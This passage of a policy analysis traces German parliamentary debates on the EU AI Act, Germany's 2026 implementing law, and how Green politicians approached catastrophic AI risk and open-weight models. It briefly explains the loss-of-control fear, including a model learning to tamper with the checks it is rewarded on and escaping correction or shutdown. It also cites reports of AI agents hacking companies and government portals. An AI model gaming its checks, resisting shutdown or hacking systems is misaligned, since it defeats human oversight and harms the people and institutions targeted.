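Brandl thought most of the three-country paper had not made it into the deal, and he was closer to the truth than Brantner. The final law imposes duties even on the makers of smaller general-purpose models. They must document the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. A code of practice helps companies show they comply, but it does not replace these duties. Brantner could still claim some success because, as Meyer-Cabri said, the deal regulated models less than the European Parliament had originally wanted.

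The agreement is closer to what Rößner had asked for in November than to the government's paper. It includes stricter rules for the most powerful models and a copyright obligation. Rößner welcomed the agreement but didn't claim it as a victory.

Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU called the deal the "worst of both worlds", arguing that the law would burden foundation models with bureaucracy while allowing states to build the infrastructure for facial recognition. He also worried that developers might have to give the Commission trade secrets, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Brantner replied that the rules for models consisted only of transparency duties and did not create excessive bureaucracy. Mordhorst was pleased to hear someone from the CDU/CSU speak so clearly against biometric surveillance, which he said was a first for him, and encouraged Jarzombek to win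 over his colleagues.

Volker Wissing, the FDP digital minister, was less enthusiastic about the deal than Brantner. He said Germany did not want Europe to become the most heavily regulated market, and that the government would examine the text constructively but not uncritically. Brandl, from the opposition, told Wissing that he found his position on the AI Act very appealing, which was more support than Wissing had from the Greens in his own coalition.

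Rößner was more interested in how some 200 German authorities would enforce the law. She reminded the government how difficult it had already been to implement the Digital Services Act in a federal state. Armand Zorn of the SPD pressed the government to choose a supervisor soon. Brantner agreed that the government should decide quickly, but it had not yet done so.

### The German law of 2026

Germany then took two and a half years. Each member state had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, as the federal government acknowledged in its bill (Bundesregierung, 2026). The traffic-light coalition had collapsed before it could pass a law, and the new government of CDU/CSU and SPD did not bring its bill to the Bundestag until March 2026.

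The Bundestag (2026) passed the law on 11 June. The Federal Law Gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) published it on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, almost a year after the deadline. The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, became the central supervisor. Other authorities keep their own areas. For example, the financial regulator BaFin supervises much of the financial sector.

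This partly answers Rößner's question about the 200 authorities, but the agency's coordination centre can't issue instructions to the other authorities, which the internet industry association eco (2026) criticised. If two authorities interpret the same rule differently, the centre can advise them but can't order either to change its decision. The CDU/CSU had warned against this kind of fragmented supervision in 2023. Its coalition added a committee of federal and state authorities to the bill, and the government has to review the whole structure within 18 months and again within three years.

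In the digital committee, the CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the bill, the Greens and the AfD voted against it, and Die Linke abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Greens had long supported the EU regulation but opposed the German law implementing it. On the day of that vote, the committee also rejected the Greens' own motion of October 2025. In the debate on the motion, the Greens explained that they opposed the bill because supervision remained too weak, with too few resources, unclear responsibilities and no truly independent control, according to the Bundestag's report of the same title on that motion (2026).

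They also wanted a compulsory public register of the AI that authorities use, which Rößner had called for in 2023. The coalition added a different register to the law. It covers high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, and is not public, which makes sense because a public list could help attackers.

Business associations were more positive. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the law because it would give companies more legal certainty and clarify which authority was responsible for what. This supports Rößner's argument that companies want clear rules, at least about who supervises them.

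### Loosening the AI Act

The parties also disagreed about changing the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws that would postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Companies would have until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks. By 2 August 2026 the omnibus had postponed part of the AI Act, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026), an article for small and medium-sized companies. The Act as a whole, including its bans, remains in force.

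In their October motion, the Greens had opposed any delay, but in June 2026 the CDU/CSU thanked the government for its work on the AI part of the package. The SPD, which had governed with the Greens when the EU negotiated the Act, now said that developments in Europe had made the motion obsolete.

The case for postponement is reasonable, because companies can hardly follow technical standards that do not exist. But a delay makes rejected job applicants wait longer for protection and penalises companies that prepared on time. It also weakens the Greens' argument about legal certainty, since a company that has seen the EU move one deadline may expect it to move the next.

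The CDU/CSU's power has changed more than its position since 2023. Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt, who signed that year's motion for the group, became chancellor and interior minister in 2025. That October, the Greens opposed plans by Dobrindt's ministry to compare faces with images from the internet, so Jarzombek's criticism of facial recognition evidently did not become CDU/CSU policy. The Greens and the CDU/CSU have moved closer on sovereignty. Lenhard and colleagues argued for European AI in July 2026 partly because of the dependence on foreign suppliers that the CDU/CSU had warned about three years earlier.

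The FDP lost its Bundestag seats in 2025, so it had no vote on any of this and can no longer question ministers or table motions there. This makes little difference to the regulation of models, because the CDU/CSU now argues for lighter rules from inside the government. The Greens probably miss the FDP more on surveillance, because it was the only party to their right that regularly raised civil rights in the committee's AI debates.

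## How did Rößner and the Greens treat catastrophic risk from AI?

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the fear that such models could do harm on a very large scale. Rößner and the Greens had mostly worried about software already in use, such as facial recognition or programs that help decide on benefits. On 15 November Rößner's committee asked the German government about the summit's results.

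### Why some people fear a catastrophe

People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI usually have misuse or loss of control in mind. An example of misuse is someone with little scientific training making a biological weapon with a model's help. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

The fear of losing control comes from the way developers make these systems. They train a model by rewarding results that score well, then test it to find out what it has learned, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. If they reward a model for code that passes a set of checks, it may learn to program well or to tamper with the checks, and the score looks the same either way. Balde (2026), in *Gezüchtet, nicht gebaut* ("Bred, not built"), an essay for a foundation close to the CDU, objects that we do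 not fully understand AI systems and are developing the next stage anyway.

The most capable models get most of the attention because new abilities tend to appear in them first and developers can't reliably predict those abilities. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, said at the summit that nobody in the room knew for sure whether the next jumps in computing power would bring new capabilities or harms, according to Computer Weekly. If a mistake could be irreversible, governments can't wait for an accident before regulating. Even a small probability matters a great deal, since a one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The weak point in this argument is the one per cent figure, because nobody can derive it from past cases and experts' guesses differ enormously.

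People who share this fear have proposed measures ranging from safety tests to a ban. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute was calling for a ban on superintelligence, as the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records.

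The summit's outcome was much milder. Governments and companies, including Germany, the United States, France, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed that states should lead the testing of the next generation of models before release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

### Starting from present harms

More than 100 organisations told the British prime minister before the summit that it was a "missed opportunity", too concerned with speculative risks and dominated by large technology companies, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (2023).

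Civil-society groups that did attend made a fuller case in their *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), citing a decade of evidence of discrimination, breaches of privacy and security, and harm to competition. They also argued that a society without the laws and regulators to handle current problems would be unprepared for future ones. For example, an authority that had never inspected a benefits program would probably struggle to inspect a frontier model.

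The two camps want several of the same things. The communique's signatories demanded independent testing, rather than self-assessment by companies, at every stage of an AI system's development and use. They also demanded legal liability and regulators who can impose sanctions. Someone who fears a loss of control could support all of these demands, and one of the signatories was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks.

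They disagree more about which systems to test. A program that sorts job applications can discriminate against thousands of people while using a tiny fraction of the computing power that goes into a frontier model. A frontier model could help a terrorist even if nobody uses it for hiring or policing. Rules for one danger don't cover the other, so there is a good reason for the AI Act to have both high-risk rules and extra duties for models with systemic risk.

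### The committee's debate on the summit

In the committee, Parsa Marvi of the SPD put the campaigners' criticism to the government. Anna Christmann, the Green commissioner at the economics ministry, said the focus on frontier AI was important because more developments were still to come, but that the government also had to closely watch the effects of current models. She wanted international talks to cover both.

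The FDP was more concerned that the summit had neglected AI's benefits. Maximilian Mordhorst asked how much the participants had discussed opportunities. Benjamin Brake of the FDP-led digital ministry conceded that the main focus had been on risks, some of them much further in the future, but said the ministers had held a session on opportunities, where Germany emphasised health. The Greens in government agreed with the FDP on this point. Christmann said that Robert Habeck, the Green vice-chancellor, had pushed for the leaders' summary to mention opportunities right at the start.

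Tobias Bacherle, speaking for the Green group, sounded less impressed by the summit. He said Britain had now "opened another party" alongside the G7 and other forums, and asked how the summit's new expert panel would relate to the UN's advisory body on AI. The Greens had asked for a UN summit on AI in 2018. Bacherle also regretted that the talks were always a bit "risk focused", but he said this in passing in a question about international bodies, so it is weak evidence of his views on catastrophic risk.

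Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked whether the German government planned a safety institute like those announced in Britain and the United States, and Daniela Kluckert, the digital ministry's parliamentary state secretary, said it did not. Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke asked whether, given the risks it had acknowledged at the summit, the government still opposed outside safety checks on high-risk systems before they went on sale. Christmann said it was still opposed, according to the Bundestag's minutes.

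So Germany had backed state-led tests for frontier models, but not compulsory outside tests for the high-risk systems that decide about people's jobs and benefits. There is a practical case for this, because only a handful of companies make frontier models, while very many make high-risk systems. But it left Germany without its own institute for testing frontier models, and reliant on companies' own checks for much of the testing of high-risk systems.

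### Rößner's question about an open letter

Rößner spoke for the Greens in the first round. After criticising the CDU/CSU's motion, she asked about an open letter that participating organisations had written after the summit, linking it to open source and to an order US President Joe Biden had issued shortly before. She said there was a great fear that closed, proprietary systems would benefit and that openness and security would suffer, and she asked how the government was discussing this.

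Rößner did not name the letter, and no single letter fits everything she said. The communique came from organisations at the summit, but it does not mention open source. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* fits the substance of what she said much better. Its signatories, eventually more than 1,800, called it naive at best to think that only tight proprietary control of foundation models could protect against large-scale harm. But they signed as individuals, and many had nothing to do with the summit.

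Rößner most likely meant Mozilla's letter or conflated the two. They are easy to confuse because both appeared in the week of the summit and at least four people, including the researchers Alondra Nelson and Deborah Raji, signed both.

Rößner was more worried about Biden's order than Mozilla was. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) welcomed much of it, including its instruction to collect views on the risks and benefits of openly available models. Mozilla was more worried by people who used the fear of extinction to argue for rules that would shut down open-source AI. Others objected to the order itself. The investor Martin Casado and the AI researcher Andrew Ng thought it could affect the open-source community, according to the Press Herald, and Casado expected its reporting duties to make development more expensive.

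Christmann replied that the summit had discussed open source without reaching a conclusion. Daniela Brönstrup, an official from her ministry who had attended, said Habeck had raised the subject himself because he thought open source offered openness but also gave attackers a way in. The scientists had disagreed sharply, and Brönstrup expected the new expert panel to take up the question.

### Can an open model be safe?

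The usual safety case for open-source software is that many people can read the code, so someone finds a fault, the developers publish a correction, and users install it. Mozilla's signatories apply the same argument to AI. They say that independent researchers can examine an open model for bias and security flaws, regulators depend less on what the company tells them, and small companies can build on the model without a large rival's permission.

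When a developer releases a foundation model openly, it publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download and run them. If researchers later discover that the model gives useful instructions for a biological weapon, the developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the existing copies. With a closed model, the company can block users, add a filter or withdraw the model.

Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that this takes less and less computing power, which gives malicious actors more opportunities. Nobody can monitor what they do with a copy on their own machines.

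Mozilla answers that people abuse proprietary technology too. This is true, but it doesn't address the problem that published weights can't be recalled. A better reply is that most models aren't dangerous enough for this to matter, while all open models bring the benefits of competition and scrutiny. That suggests testing the most capable models before anyone publishes their weights and leaving the rest alone. The AI Act partly follows this approach, since its exceptions for open-source models don't apply to those with systemic risk.

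Rößner's fear that safety rules would favour proprietary systems was still reasonable. Large companies can more easily afford tests and reports, and a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would effectively ban open ones. But companies have not divided strictly by business model. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes its money mainly from closed models, joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in warning against premature restrictions on models with open weights, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*.

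### Bengio's criticism of Germany

In the debate, Joana Cotar brought up Yoshua Bengio's criticism that Germany was obstructing the AI Act. His complaint was mainly about the rules for general-purpose AI. Bengio had signed the call for a pause and was to chair the summit's expert panel, to which Germany had already nominated Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

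These rules matter more than almost anything else in the Act to someone who fears a catastrophe. A criminal who wants a weapon will not obey rules about how to use a model, and a company that builds a product on the model can't remove its dangerous abilities. Only the developer can test for those abilities before release. The German position, which soon became the three-country paper, would have left much of what these rules cover to codes of conduct.

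Christmann answered in general terms about finishing the negotiations and helping European developers. Cotar then asked whether the government had discussed the accusation with Bengio at the summit. Brönstrup confirmed that she had spoken to Bengio there, but did not say what about. Neither Christmann nor Brönstrup addressed whether the most capable models needed binding rules of their own.

A supporter of Germany's position could have drawn a better answer from *Keep Open Source Free* (Ng, 2023), written the same month. Ng said that France and Germany had objected "with good reason" to provisions that would burden companies building foundation models, and that governments should distinguish between regulating a technology and regulating its applications. But he also wrote that the objection had derailed the AI Act, which put him closer to Bengio than to Christmann on the facts. The delay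 turned out to be short, with an agreement reached in December. Rößner supported duties that rise with risk, which put her nearer to Bengio than to her own government on this question.

### What Rößner said about extinction or a pause

Rößner did not mention extinction, loss of control or a pause in her question about the summit or in her opening remarks at the May 2023 hearing on generative AI. At the hearing, she spoke about rights, consumer protection, disinformation and medical chatbots. She also quoted a Konstantin Wecker song in which people are bred for intelligence but not for humanity, and asked how to shape a world where humans and AI coexist.

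In the Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog* (2023) for the hearing, the committee asked the experts how far they shared the concerns in the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, and whether the letter's demands made sense. The list does not show who proposed the question.

Rößner's remarks show what she put first, but not how likely she thought a catastrophe was, so they don't establish that she rejected these concerns. In May she was introducing a hearing for the whole committee, and in November each group had three minutes per round to cover both the summit and the CDU/CSU's motion.

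### The Greens and frontier AI since 2025

The part of the Green group's October 2025 motion that comes closest to catastrophic risk is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Lenhard and colleagues wanted the government to examine the new risks they saw for consumers, data protection, IT security and competition. They did not mention a loss of control, but they opposed delaying the AI Act, including its duties for models with systemic risk.

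None of the fifteen demands in the group's July 2026 motion is about catastrophic risk. Lenhard and colleagues asked the government to strengthen open-source models at European level, without setting any conditions about misuse. They did not repeat Habeck's comparison to a double-edged sword, perhaps because the Greens were thinking mainly of specialised models for industry, which are less dangerous.

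In the autumn the group addressed AI safety more directly, as heads of AI companies and governments began to discuss slowing development. On 25 September the Bundestag debated AI regulation at the Greens' request, and speakers from several groups thanked them for it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reported that members of various groups called for more safety and more European or German independence in AI.

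Two weeks later, the Greens announced an online discussion titled "AI out of control?", with Rebecca Lenhard and Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament. Notz (2026), in *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?“*, wrote that politicians should follow neither the industry's sales promises nor dramatic risk scenarios alone, but should focus on which dangers have a sound scientific basis and which safeguards are really necessary. This takes the subject seriously, but it leaves open how to handle the hard case, in which sound evidence comes only after it is too late to act. Neither the two motions nor this announcement commits the group to a pause or a slowdown.

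The party has used much stronger language than its parliamentary group. A motion for the party's December 2026 conference in Berlin warned that AI could spread biological weapons, and cited incidents in which AI agents had hacked companies and government portals. On whether increasingly autonomous AI could, at worst, wipe out humanity, the motion said "we don't know". It called for guaranteed human control of AI and for the party's executive to make the subject a priority in 2027.

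Schachenmayr's *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03* reproduces the same draft, which repeats the call for 100 billion euros for European AI. The amendment itself would limit new data centres to 25 megawatts, far less than companies use to train the largest models. The purpose was to save energy, land and water, but the limit would also keep frontier training out of Germany.

Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026) reports that the Greens at the conference wanted to shape AI development in Europe rather than slow it, although younger speakers, too, tended to stress the risks. This does not show what the party thinks about slowing frontier AI, because most of the companies that would have to slow down are in the United States and China.
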